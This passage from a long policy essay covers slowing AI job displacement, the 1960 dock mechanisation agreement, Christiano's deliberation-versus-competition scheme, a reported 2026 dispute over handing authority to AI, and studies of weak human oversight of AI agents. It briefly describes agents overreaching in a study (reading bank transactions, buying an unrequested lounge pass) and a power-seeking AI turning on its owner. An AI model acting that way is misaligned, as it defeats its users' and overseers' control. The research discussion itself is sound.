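where *g* is the social value of a dollar to an affected worker compared with a dollar to the average person, and *h* is how much income those workers lose for each extra dollar that firms spend on the technology. With *g* at 1.5 and *h* at 0.2, the tax is 10%. Ten years later most of them have found other work, so *g* might be 1.1 and *h* 0.1, which gives a tax of 1%. Lehr and Restrepo computed temporary taxes of this type for two changes in the United States, the automation of routine jobs and the growth of Chinese imports. Their formulas allow for income taxes and assistance programmes that already help the losers.

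In both models, workers can move into other occupations. If AI also takes over those occupations, a temporary tax only postpones the loss, and the government needs to provide long-term income support as well. The delay may still be worthwhile, since it gives the government time to set up that support while most people are still earning.

Managers can also misjudge what they gain. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, argues that AI's visible output hides the skills a firm still depends on, so the firm stops hiring juniors and a few years later has too few people who understand its systems. Rohde cites a 2025 trial by METR in which experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. Current tools are far better, so the 19% is out of date, but a manager who relies on staff impressions could make the same mistake today.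 Rohde describes a mechanism but does not measure how many firms it has affected. Firms adopt too early when others bear part of the damage, as Acemoglu and Lensman point out, and this is a separate reason for delay.

### How much difference a few years make

Suppose an occupation employs 1,000,000 people and has to shrink to 500,000. Each year 5% of the remaining workers retire or leave by choice, and employers hire nobody new. If the reduction has to be finished in two years, 1,000,000 × 0.95² = 902,500 people are left at the end, so employers have to dismiss about 402,500. If it can take ten years, 598,700 are left and employers have to dismiss about 98,700. If it can take about thirteen and a half years, they don't have to dismiss anybody.

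These figures assume that employers wait until the end to dismiss anyone. If the occupation instead shrinks by the same percentage every year for ten years, employers dismiss about 127,000 people, which is still less than a third of the two-year figure. The total is higher than if they had waited because some of the people they dismiss early would have left anyway.

The result is more sensitive to how quickly people leave. If only 3% leave each year, the ten-year figure rises from 98,700 to about 237,000. This could happen if AI affects many occupations at the same time, because workers quit less when other employers aren't hiring. A slow transition therefore works best when the rest of the economy is healthy, although voters feel the least need for one at those times.

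Dismissing fewer people leaves fewer openings for young people. In the example, nobody can enter the occupation for ten years. If employers took on 10,000 trainees at the end of each year, they would have to dismiss about 179,000 people instead of 98,700. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar pattern in American payrolls, where experienced workers kept their jobs and employers hired fewer beginners. A policy that only prevents layoffs would reinforce that pattern.

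### Taxes, credits, insurance and notice

In June 2026 Amodei proposed measures to slow or reduce job displacement, including wage insurance, tax incentives for employers that avoid layoffs, training grants and better matching of workers to jobs. He wants society to accept some inefficiency in return, and expects productivity gains from AI to offset much of the cost. Governments could also tax automation, require notice of layoffs, strengthen workers' bargaining rights or subsidise tools that assist people. These measures differ in how much they help people who have not been hired yet.

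| Measure | How it works | Effect on people not yet hired |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary automation tax | Makes replacing work with AI more expensive | Positive, because hiring becomes cheaper by comparison |
| Retention credit | Pays employers to keep staff | None, unless it also covers new hires |
| Wage insurance | Pays part of the difference between an old wage and a lower new one | None, because they have no old wage |
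| Notice and consultation | Delays layoffs by weeks or months | None |
| Collective bargaining | Lets workers trade new methods for guarantees | Often negative, because current members do the negotiating |
| Support for assistive AI | Encourages tools that make workers more productive | Positive if the tools make beginners worth hiring |

An automation tax comes closest to the policies the two models support, but AI may be too cheap for a modest tax to matter. If a $5,000 subscription can replace a worker who costs $60,000 a year, a 15% tax adds $750 to the subscription. The tax would have to reach 1,100% to make the software cost as much as the worker. The Lehr and Restrepo formula could justify a very high rate, since a dollar spent on cheap AI can displace several dollars of wages, but a legislature probably wouldn't pass such a tax.

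The software is also hard to define. An accounting package may contain an AI agent that replaces three clerks, and the seller can call it a spreadsheet feature. A tax on all AI spending avoids disputes over which products replace workers, but it falls equally on tools that help people do their jobs. A more practical first step is to stop favouring automation in the tax system. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at roughly 25% to 33% and equipment and software at about 5%. Congress could narrow that difference without deciding what counts as AI.

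Employers are more likely to accept retention credits, but most of the money goes to jobs that were never in danger. Suppose a firm with 1,000 employees plans to cut 100, and a credit of $5,000 per employee persuades it to cut only 60. The government pays the credit for 940 people to save 40 jobs, or $117,500 per job saved. It could pay only for staff above some baseline, but firms would exaggerate how many people they had planned to dismiss. The United States offered a retention credit during the pandemic, and in September 2023 the tax authority stopped processing new claims because so many looked dubious.

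Wage insurance is better supported by evidence. An American programme for workers who lost jobs to trade paid those aged 50 or over half the difference between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years, if the new job paid less than $50,000. A worker whose pay fell from $48,000 to $36,000 would have received $6,000 in the first year and $4,000 in the second. In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers on either side of the age limit. Eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more overall, and the programme roughly paid for itself. Wage insurance reduces workers' financial losses from displacement, but it doesn't slow automation and may even speed it up by weakening resistance to it. It also pays nothing until the worker has found a new job, so it doesn't help her in the months when Beraja and Zorzi's borrowing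 problem is worst.

Notice periods are usually short compared with the time people need to retrain. Large American employers generally have to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. European Union law also requires employers to consult workers' representatives and try to reach an agreement before collective dismissals. Consultation can change a plan if it starts before the firm has bought the software. A firm can avoid both duties by dismissing people in small batches, or by freezing recruitment instead of dismissing anyone.

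Employment in the ADP data held up where people used AI mainly as an aid, which gives some support to policies that promote assistive AI. Governments could fund tools that let a nurse or a junior lawyer handle harder cases, and hospitals and courts could prefer such tools when they buy software. This could prolong the period in which a person with AI does better work than AI alone. But the same general-purpose models can usually both assist workers and replace them. A tool that drafts a contract for a lawyer to correct may later draft one that needs no correction, and the employer saves most of the money only once nobody has to check the work.

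### The Pacific docks in 1960

Longshoremen on the US Pacific coast negotiated the terms on which machines would replace them. In the 1950s they unloaded most ships by hand. Their contract fixed the size of each gang, and other rules limited each sling load to 2,100 pounds and required them to handle some cargo twice. Their union, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union, used its hiring halls to control who worked. Employers wanted to abolish the restrictive rules and bring in machines. The union's president, Harry Bridges, concluded that his members could delay this for some years but not prevent it, and that they should sell the rules while employers would still pay for them.

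In 1959 the employers paid $1.5 million for a one-year truce while both sides studied the problem. The two sides signed the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement on 18 October 1960, and it ran until the middle of 1966. Employers gained the right to use machines, heavier loads and smaller gangs. In return they promised not to lay off fully registered longshoremen because of the new methods, and to pay another $5 million a year into a fund, bringing the total to $29 million.

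The fund mainly paid for retirement benefits and a pay guarantee. A man who retired at 65 after 25 years' service received $7,920 on top of his pension. If he left at 62, he could take the same amount as $220 a month for three years, which gave older men a reason to leave early. The fund also guaranteed fully registered men the equivalent of 35 hours' pay a week if mechanisation reduced their work, though not if trade declined.

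Trade grew quickly, partly because of the Vietnam War, and the fund never had to pay out the wage guarantee. The unspent money went to the fully registered men. In *Collective Bargaining and Productivity* (1969), the economist Paul Hartman found that productivity had risen sharply and that employers had saved far more than they paid. The union probably settled for too little money, although neither side could have known in 1960 how busy the ports would be.

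Other workers did worse. The guarantee did not cover casual workers or the partly registered men known as B men, who took the jobs that full members did not take and had no vote in the union. In 1963 the union and the employers struck 82 B men in San Francisco off the register for allegedly breaking the hiring rules, and the men fought the decision in court for years without success. Men in the holds worked harder because the loads were heavier. Nobody in the negotiations represented the young men who would have become longshoremen in the 1970s but never got the jobs.

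The full members also had regrets. The next contract, in 1966, dropped the wage guarantee and let employers keep skilled equipment operators as permanent staff, which undermined the hiring halls' practice of sharing work equally. Containers also let employers move packing and unpacking to inland warehouses, where other workers did it for lower pay. Both issues led to a strike in 1971 and 1972 that closed the coast's ports for 134 days.

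The agreement made employers pay to mechanise and stopped them from saving money by dismissing full members, but it did not limit how fast they could mechanise. These terms were possible because one union covered the whole coast and ships had few other places to unload. Most office workers whose jobs AI can do have far less leverage. Only about 6% of American private-sector workers belong to a union, and a company can send a contract or an insurance claim to another country in a second.

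### Ways around the rules

Offshoring is the easiest way for companies to avoid a tax or ban on layoffs. A bank that has to pay $10,000 for each claims handler it replaces can close the department and buy the service from a supplier abroad that uses the same AI. The workers still lose their jobs, and the government collects nothing. A tax on domestic customers' use of AI services would work better because, like value-added tax, it would also cover imports. Tax officials would still have to find out how much of an imported service was done by AI.

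New firms can avoid most of these measures without relocating. Retention credits, notice periods and union contracts protect people who already have jobs, so they barely affect a company founded with twelve employees and a thousand AI agents. Amodei says teams of a few people are already building businesses with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Suppose an established insurer spends $30 per policy on wages out of total costs of $100, while a new one spends $5 and has the same other costs. The new insurer can charge 25% less. If the law stops the established insurer from cutting staff, the insurer loses customers until it fails, and all its employees lose their jobs at once. A slower pace is therefore much easier to maintain in schools, hospitals and government offices, which new competitors can't easily undercut, than in insurance or software.

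Binding rules can last too long. Diesel locomotives had no fire to tend, but American railways kept firemen on most of them under a 1937 agreement, and began to eliminate most of the posts only after federal arbitration in 1963. Because the agreement protected the position, railways replaced each fireman who retired with another who had just as little to do. The dock agreement became less expensive over time because it protected only named men, who gradually retired. A government that wants to slow replacement without preserving pointless work could also protect current workers rather than their positions, and reserve some of the money for trainees, who were left out in 1960.

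## Whether AI can take over work without taking over decisions

Taxes and union contracts can slow the replacement of workers, but AI may still end up doing most of the work. A society could accept this and try to keep the power to set goals. AI would drive the trucks, design the drugs and draft the budgets, while people decided where the trucks should go, which diseases to tackle first and how much tax to pay. If people can hand over the work without also handing over the decisions, a country could automate quickly and still choose its own future.

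That default can happen without anyone wanting it. At a Federal Reserve event in July 2025, Sam Altman described a future in which people rely on AI systems they can't really understand, and society can "veer off" in a strange direction without malice on anyone's part (The Washington Times, 2025). Company owners would also have a financial reason to let it happen. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, OpenAI co-founder Schulman (2023) predicted that AI will outperform people at basically all jobs and that companies run by AI could then operate much faster than companies run by people. He suggested that AI systems ask for a person's approval before any important step.

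### From doing a task to governing

An AI system can do a task, choose how to do it, choose which tasks matter, or govern, which means making the rules everybody has to follow. The table places five kinds of work on this scale.

| | Doing the task | Choosing how | Choosing what matters | Governing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Steering and braking | Picking the route | Deciding where to go | Setting speed limits |
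| Drug design | Predicting how a molecule behaves | Picking a protein to target | Choosing which disease to work on | Deciding what risks patients may take |
| Hiring | Sorting applications | Picking the criteria | Deciding which jobs to create | Writing discrimination law |
| Budgets | Adding up costs | Finding a cheaper way to run a service | Dividing money between schools and roads | Deciding who may tax and spend |
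| Law | Finding precedents | Choosing an argument | Deciding which cases to bring | Passing laws and settling disputes |

Most people would let AI find legal precedents but not pass laws. Tasks in between are harder to judge, because choosing a method often means choosing a goal too. Suppose a firm asks its AI for applicants who will stay at least five years. The AI might reject people who seem likely to have children, and the firm would then have a policy on parents that no manager chose. An AI that designs a cancer drug from start to finish might have to pick between one that gives patients eight more months with constant nausea and one that gives them six comfortable months. Patients disagree about which is better, so the AI couldn't make that choice on chemistry alone.

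Whoever draws up the options also has a lot of power. Suppose a health minister can fund three of 20 projects and asks an AI for a shortlist of five. The shortlist reduces her choice from 1,140 possible combinations to ten. She makes the final decision, but the AI has already ruled out more than 99% of the combinations. She would keep much more control if she could ask for a second shortlist based on different criteria, and if her staff knew the field well enough to notice what the first one left out.

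### Letting AI compete while people deliberate

The AI researcher Paul Christiano described a version of this separation for a whole civilisation in his 2021 essay *Decoupling deliberation from competition*. By deliberation he means thinking about what we want, learning about the world, resolving disagreements and finding better ways to do these things. Competition includes making money, running political campaigns, advertising and fighting wars.

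Competition distorts deliberation because it rewards whatever helps people win. A political party that spends a year working out what it thinks about AI tutors may lose an election to one with a catchy slogan. A general who doesn't trust an AI system may deploy it anyway because the enemy has one. Christiano worries that people will delegate to whichever AI is available first, adopt the ideologies that spread most easily, and gradually become the kind of people who can win a fight.

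The direct remedy would be to pause competition until people have worked out what they want. This would be extremely hard, since they would have to stop wars and all economic development that could give somebody an advantage later. Christiano's alternative is to let competition continue but keep it from affecting the result of deliberation. A pause also prevents that effect, by having people finish deliberating before they start competing. Even without AI, people can compete now and deliberate later, but many years of competition would change them, and they might reach different conclusions than they would have at the start.

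Trusted AI could separate the work from the decisions much more cleanly. Christiano imagines two people, Alice and Bob, who each have an AI that does what its owner wants. The AIs earn money, fight if necessary and keep their owners safe. Meanwhile, Alice and Bob take their time deciding what they want, then tell their AIs how to use the influence the AIs have gained. Eventually the AIs are so much more productive than their owners that whether Alice and Bob take part hardly affects the competition.

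Christiano's scheme works only if trusted AI competes about as well as any other kind. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal wealth and Bob's AI doubles his every year. Alice's AI is more careful, so her wealth grows by 80% a year. After ten years, her share of their combined wealth has fallen from 50% to 26%. If the growth rates were 10% and 8%, she would still have 45%. Her wealth grows a fifth more slowly than Bob's in both cases, but she loses much more of her share when the economy grows fast. Pacing would therefore make the scheme easier to carry out.

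If Alice can't trust her AI, the scheme backfires. The most competitive AI may be one that seeks power for itself. Alice might have to build it to keep up with Bob, and later find it competing with her too. Society's values would then follow the goals of whichever AI systems competed best.

Even with trustworthy AI, persuasion is a problem because people use it both to deliberate and to compete. Alice can learn from Bob's arguments, but Bob's AI may have chosen them because they are likely to persuade her. If she stops listening, she can't learn from him. Christiano suggests that people could deliberate in separate groups for a long time, or agree early on to avoid some kinds of manipulation. But groups that have been apart may be hostile when they meet again, and he doubts that anyone can completely separate deliberation from competition.

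A compromise can also fail because the competition ends before the negotiation does. Before Alice and Bob know who will become more powerful, both would gladly promise to treat the loser well. But if they negotiate for ten years and the competition is over in two, the winner then has little reason to promise anything. They could hurry, but the scheme was meant to avoid a rushed agreement. Christiano's suggestions include a minimal early agreement not to look at the competition's result until they have negotiated a better agreement. He calls these ideas "pretty weird" and says he has no real solution.

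The scheme also assumes that everyone starts with something to invest. A cleaner who has no savings and no longer earns wages has no money to give an AI to compete on their behalf. More generally, Kulveit and colleagues argue that people lose influence over institutions as AI replaces their labour. This is probably the most serious objection to separating work from decisions.

Christiano imagined people deliberating for ten years or more, possibly a generation, while living recognisable lives as AI transformed the economy around them. In the discussion after the essay, he conceded that this might not be realistic. His best guess was that people would first reach some quick agreements to protect slow deliberators from falling far behind.

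### Whether good thinking needs competition

Competition also tends to shift influence from people who reason badly to those who are more careful or better informed, and Christiano finds it scary to give that up. Under his scheme, someone could control enormous resources without ever thinking about what to use them for, and a community with terrible habits of reasoning could keep its share of the future and waste it. He still favours the scheme on balance, and hopes to keep some of this pressure to think well through safer forms of competition, such as countries competing to be good places to live.

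Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money, is much more worried. He suggests that human deliberation may have progressed this far only because of competition. In his account, the European Enlightenment's habits of reasoning spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or match Western living standards. Without that pressure, standards of reasoning might drift like fashions in clothing, since people hold beliefs partly to signal which group they belong to. New technology can also disrupt good habits unintentionally, as he thinks cable news and social media have done.

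Dai also fears that people will make their errors permanent. Someone who believes a bad idea could ask an AI to lock in that belief, and no later argument would change their mind. He guessed that failures of deliberation could easily destroy more than half of the future's potential value.

Christiano guessed the loss at about 20%. He attributed 10% to easy failures, which the wisest people alive today could avoid, and thought competition might prevent half of those. He attributed the other 10% to hard failures, most of which he thought competition would not prevent. On his figures, giving up competition would lose little more than 5% of the future's value, which could be worth accepting to escape an arms race. If Dai is right about the size of the loss and competition prevents much of it, separating the two could do more harm than good.

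Christiano and Dai disagreed about the evidence, and neither measured anything. Christiano saw little empirical support for permanent backsliding. Dai replied that nobody can observe the far future, but that he could already see severe backsliding. He gave the example of people close to him whom he could not talk out of believing that the 2020 US election had been stolen. Their disagreement is hard to settle from history, because competition has rewarded propaganda as well as science.

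They agree more about lock-in. Christiano considers it the main cause of the easy failures and one of his largest worries about AI once alignment is solved. He would restrict some of the binding commitments that AI makes possible, although he admits this is paternalistic. For example, a law might stop a religious leader from setting up an AI to enforce today's doctrine on followers forever.

Dai's objection is strongest against plans that shelter people from competition for generations. A country that spends three years debating how to deploy AI would still have rival parties, newspapers and scientists with good reason to expose one another's mistakes.

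### The handover dispute of November 2026

By late 2026 some people who build AI doubted that humans would keep making the decisions at all. In October Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told a Harvard audience that the industry had a "silent consensus" that machines would replace people as the driving force of society. He said people shared this view because they thought the change was inevitable, not because they thought it was good (The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026)). He urged his listeners to reject the consensus, and in November he published a version of the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (2026).

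*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a conversation with someone at a large AI lab who expected a superintelligent and hopefully benevolent AI to rule humanity. He didn't prefer this outcome, but he saw no alternative and thought it much better than everyone dying. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, reports Teslo's estimate that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community supports a handover. One writer's estimate is weak evidence of how common the view is.

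The argument became public on 25 November, when Axios reported that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it (Mills, 2026, *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*). Mills relied on people familiar with internal discussions. She also listed earlier remarks by Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

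Leaders of rival companies had already publicly supported human control without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Altman said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Anthropic told Axios that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

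Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He said Axios had blurred the difference between AI governing society, which he opposed, and AI completing a particular task from beginning to end, about which he had a "mixed" view. His examples of such tasks were driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes him as saying that giving AI more freedom in such work is "clearly desirable in many cases" and would save many lives.

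He also accepted that society might have to delay or halt certain uses of AI while workers adjust to losing their jobs, and that companies may need to limit how independently AI builds the next generation of AI. Axios stood by its report.

Altman and Amodei disagree less than their quarrel suggests. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei calling it "a terrible idea" to hand governance to AI, and Castro quotes Altman using the same phrase about gradually handing over society's future. Amodei accused some rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products, and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him about the slogans.

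Observers disagree about whether to believe the denial. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found it consistent with Amodei's other public statements. The closest he found to a contrary statement was a 2023 company slide describing a "utopia ruled by god in a box", and he doubts the slide had full corporate approval. Williams thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and says other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. The reported views of some employees don't show what their chief executive believes, but they matter because employees help decide what the company builds.

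AI research doesn't fall clearly on either side of Amodei's useful distinction between governing and completing a task. Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's codebase in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Writing code is a task, but the code helps determine what the next model can do and how soon society has to deal with it. By asking for limits on this kind of work, Amodei accepts that automating a task can take a decision away from the public. Anthony Aguirre takes a stricter position in Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, arguing that AI must remain a human tool.

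Mowshowitz's more basic complaint is that the companies disavow a handover without a workable plan to avoid one. The computer scientist Boaz Barak has suggested using trustworthy AI to monitor other AI systems and keep people in control. Mowshowitz points out that this would require a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set one. Mowshowitz thinks every real alternative to a handover is at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI.

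### If AI makes better decisions

Mills attributes to Amodei and others the argument that people would be unreasonable, and perhaps immoral, to keep control once AI has proved better than they are at curing diseases and preventing disasters. Its supporters start with self-driving cars. If human drivers kill 40,000 people a year and AI would kill 8,000, keeping human drivers means 32,000 more deaths a year. A driver's enjoyment hardly justifies the deaths of pedestrians. The same reasoning seems to apply to flood defences and hospital budgets, and eventually to government as a whole.

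In his reply, Amodei compared the question to old arguments about autocracy. A dictator might make some decisions more efficiently than a parliament, but most democrats don't think that gives him the right to rule. Amodei wrote that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". Laws bind people who disagree with them, and those people have reason to accept the laws if they had a say and can try to change them later.

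Driving is also an unusually easy case because nearly everyone agrees on what a good journey is, and millions of journeys provide evidence of how well an AI drives. Suppose instead that an AI calculates that moving €100 million from care homes to newborn care would save more years of life. Voters could accept the figures and still refuse, because they think they owe something to the people in the care homes. Better calculation doesn't settle how much that obligation should count. A country also rewrites its constitution too rarely for anyone to gather statistics on whether AI does it better.

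The appeal to legitimacy leaves room for a lot of delegation. Parliaments already let central banks set interest rates, and they could let an AI set them as long as they could take the power back. Keeping decisions with people can also lead to deaths. If an AI would position ambulances better and a city council refuses on principle to use it, some patients will die waiting. The council would have a much better reason to refuse if it couldn't later switch the system off.

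### How often users hand over their judgement

People may also give up decisions voluntarily in conversations with AI. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They used AI models to rate each conversation on a four-level scale, from none to severe, for its potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's value judgements, or lead the user into actions that don't fit the user's values. The table gives the rates from Anthropic's summary of the study.

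| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

A moderate rating for actions meant that the user regularly left some significant decisions to the AI, and a severe one meant that the user handed over many decisions across different parts of life. Some users asked for the exact words of romantic messages, sent them with little or no change and came back for the next instruction. Sharma and colleagues don't count the loss of a skill as disempowerment unless people need that skill to understand the world or act on their values. Somebody who relies on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill but can still decide where to go. This distinction supports the idea that AI can take over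 work without taking over decisions, at least when the person whose goal it is can still tell whether the work is good.

Severe cases were rare, but at 100 million conversations a day, the rate for beliefs would mean about 76,000 severe cases daily. The share of people affected could also be much higher than the share of conversations. If each user had 200 conversations a year and severe cases occurred at random, about 14% of users would have at least one involving beliefs that year. In practice, the cases probably cluster among fewer people.

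The exact rates are uncertain. The AI ratings fell within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, so a mild case rated as moderate still counted as agreement. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured potential harm, because they saw only single conversations and could rarely tell what people did next. They found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Both figures are probably underestimates, since few people return to a chatbot to report regret.

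About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software development. People seem to keep their own judgement more often when they use AI for technical work, which is encouraging for a plan to automate that work. But the rate was about 5% for conversations about society and culture, which are closer to what a democracy has to deliberate. The study didn't cover ministers or managers using AI at work, where one bad delegation can affect thousands of people.

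In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't identify the cause. People may have grown more willing to discuss personal problems with AI, or the mix of users who leave ratings may have changed.

Users mostly asked for this kind of help, with questions such as "what should I do?" They rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion positively more often than average. Positive ratings were less common than average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but more common than average when users had adopted false beliefs.

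Companies use such preferences to train their models, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores possible answers during training. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgement, sampled up to 32 answers to each and selected the one the preference model scored highest. The selected answers were about as likely to take over the user's judgement as answers picked at random. A company that wants its AI to leave decisions with users would therefore have to train for that separately, even though some users would like the product less.

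## Rules that keep important decisions with people

Many users will let an AI make their decisions if it offers to, so a society that wants people to keep making important decisions probably needs rules. It could require AI systems to ask permission, forbid systems capable enough to manage without people, or reserve certain decisions for people by law.

### Asking permission first

Under Schulman's approval rule, which he calls a leash, developers would train the model to stop and ask a person before any consequential action, such as making a large transaction or doing anything that significantly affects somebody, like firing them. The AI itself would enforce the rule.

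To approve an action, a person would have to understand the reasons for it and its advantages and drawbacks. Clicking "OK" would not be enough, so the AI might have to teach them the background and then quiz them. Suppose an AI that runs a delivery company proposes closing one of its six depots. It would show a manager the savings and the effect on the 140 people who work there, then ask her how long deliveries in the region would take after the closure. If she couldn't answer, it would have to explain again or leave the depot open.

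An AI that wrote both the lesson and the quiz could still mislead her. She might get every question right and never learn that a cheaper lease was available. It would help if somebody else wrote the questions, such as an auditor or another company's AI.

Schulman thought developers could start on this immediately because it also protects users from fraud. An assistant that must ask before spending money or sharing a password is harder for a phishing site to trick.

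He also called the idea deeply flawed. Companies would want to drop the rule because it slows them down, and rivals without it would add to the pressure. He worried even more that once regulators got involved, every profession would have a reason to lobby for a rule barring AI from doing its work. New York's subway trains still have conductors, he said, because the conductors' union lobbied to keep them. If many professions succeeded, society would lose much of the benefit of AI.

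A legislature could limit this problem by basing the rule on what is at stake in a decision rather than on which profession makes it. For example, requiring a person to approve every dismissal protects employees. A rule that a certified accountant must sign every invoice would mostly protect accountants. The distinction is harder to draw in medicine, because the people best able to judge a treatment are also those whose jobs the rule would protect.

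### What approval costs

Suppose a bank's AI takes 10,000 consequential actions a day, and a person needs 15 minutes to understand each one. Reviewing them all takes 2,500 hours a day, or about 313 people working eight hours each. If each reviewer costs $80,000 a year, the total is about $25 million a year. A large bank could afford that but would strongly prefer to avoid the expense.

Suppose a bank's AI makes 10,000 consequential decisions a day. Reviewing the most important 1% for 15 minutes each takes 25 hours of work a day, which requires about three people. The AI makes the other 9,900 decisions without review. If the bank instead asked those three people to approve every decision, they would have less than nine seconds for each. How much control people have depends on which decisions must be reviewed and how long each review takes. A law that requires "human approval" without setting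 a review threshold or a minimum time leaves that choice to the bank.

One per cent might be enough if the AI's actions were mostly trivial or easy to undo. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public platform were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But that sample included every small step, and almost half of it was software work. Among consequential actions, the irreversible share is probably much higher. Reversible decisions can also add up. A bank can reverse any one loan refusal on appeal, but thousands of refusals could cut a neighbourhood off from credit before anybody noticed.

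If the AI picks the top 1%, it controls which actions people see. The bank could check the ranking by having people review 100 random actions a day from the remaining 9,900, which would take three more reviewers. If 2% of those actions were bad, each day's sample would have about an 87% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), though the reviewers would still have to recognise it as bad.

### How well people review

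Software developers have had more practice than anyone else at approving an AI's actions, because coding agents ask before they run a command or change a file, but their record is poor. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked with the agent, and each was asked at some point to approve a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% among testers who saw the command early in a session to about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

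An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands. In August Anthropic made it the default for individual and team subscriptions, so the agent no longer asks these users about every action. The company had a commercial reason to like this result, since agents get more done without interruptions, and the testers may have been careless because the code wasn't their own. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. It also found that users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them before it started work. People seem to think harder about one question that covers a whole task than about the fortieth question on its details, which is a good reason to ask them fewer, broader questions.

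Experienced users approve more automatically. In Anthropic's earlier study, new users let the agent run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Some of them had probably switched from approving actions to watching the agent, which can be real oversight if the agent works slowly enough to follow. Others had stopped doing either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners. In that survey, 40.2% said they let agents run with little active monitoring, and about a third said they had grown less careful about permissions. One developer said that with three hours left before a deadline, he was "not going to read anything."

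People outside the software industry did somewhat better, but not well. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 of them supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who decided on each action separately still approved 40% of the overreaching actions.

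Another group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions the agent asked them about. No real money was at stake, and some participants may have wanted the lounge pass. But all the groups reported a high level of control, so a regulator can't rely on overseers' own reports to judge whether oversight works.

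Experiments on AI advice in general differ widely in how often people follow wrong advice. Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people reasoning problems and a chatbot that was secretly wrong some of the time. In one experiment with 359 participants, people followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*. A small bonus and immediate feedback raised the share of wrong answers people rejected from 20% to 42% (PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*). In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), by contrast, members of the public followed wrong advice in only 9% of trials and West Point cadets in 3.9%, and both groups rejected good advice more often than they followed wrong advice. The tasks differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but people clearly don't defer to AI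 in every setting.

Human approval can also make decisions worse when people reject good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the medical evidence. In one trial, doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases and doctors without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. People and AI combined much better in a Swedish breast-screening trial, where radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and had 44% less reading to do. That task is narrow, and the radiologists could look at the same image as the AI.

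Reviewers may also lose the skill that makes their review useful. In one study that Sánchez cites, doctors' rate of finding precancerous growths without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they had used it routinely. This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused the drop. Training doesn't reliably solve the problem, since doctors in a separate trial who had been trained to understand AI were still misled by a model's mistakes.

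### Building AI that stays a tool

If people review badly, a society could restrict how much AI systems can do without human involvement. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes a limit based on three properties: autonomy (acting independently), generality (handling many kinds of task) and intelligence (doing them well). Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, would allow systems that are strong in one or two of these, which he calls Tool AI, and ban those that match or exceed top human ability in all three.

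| System | Strong in | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
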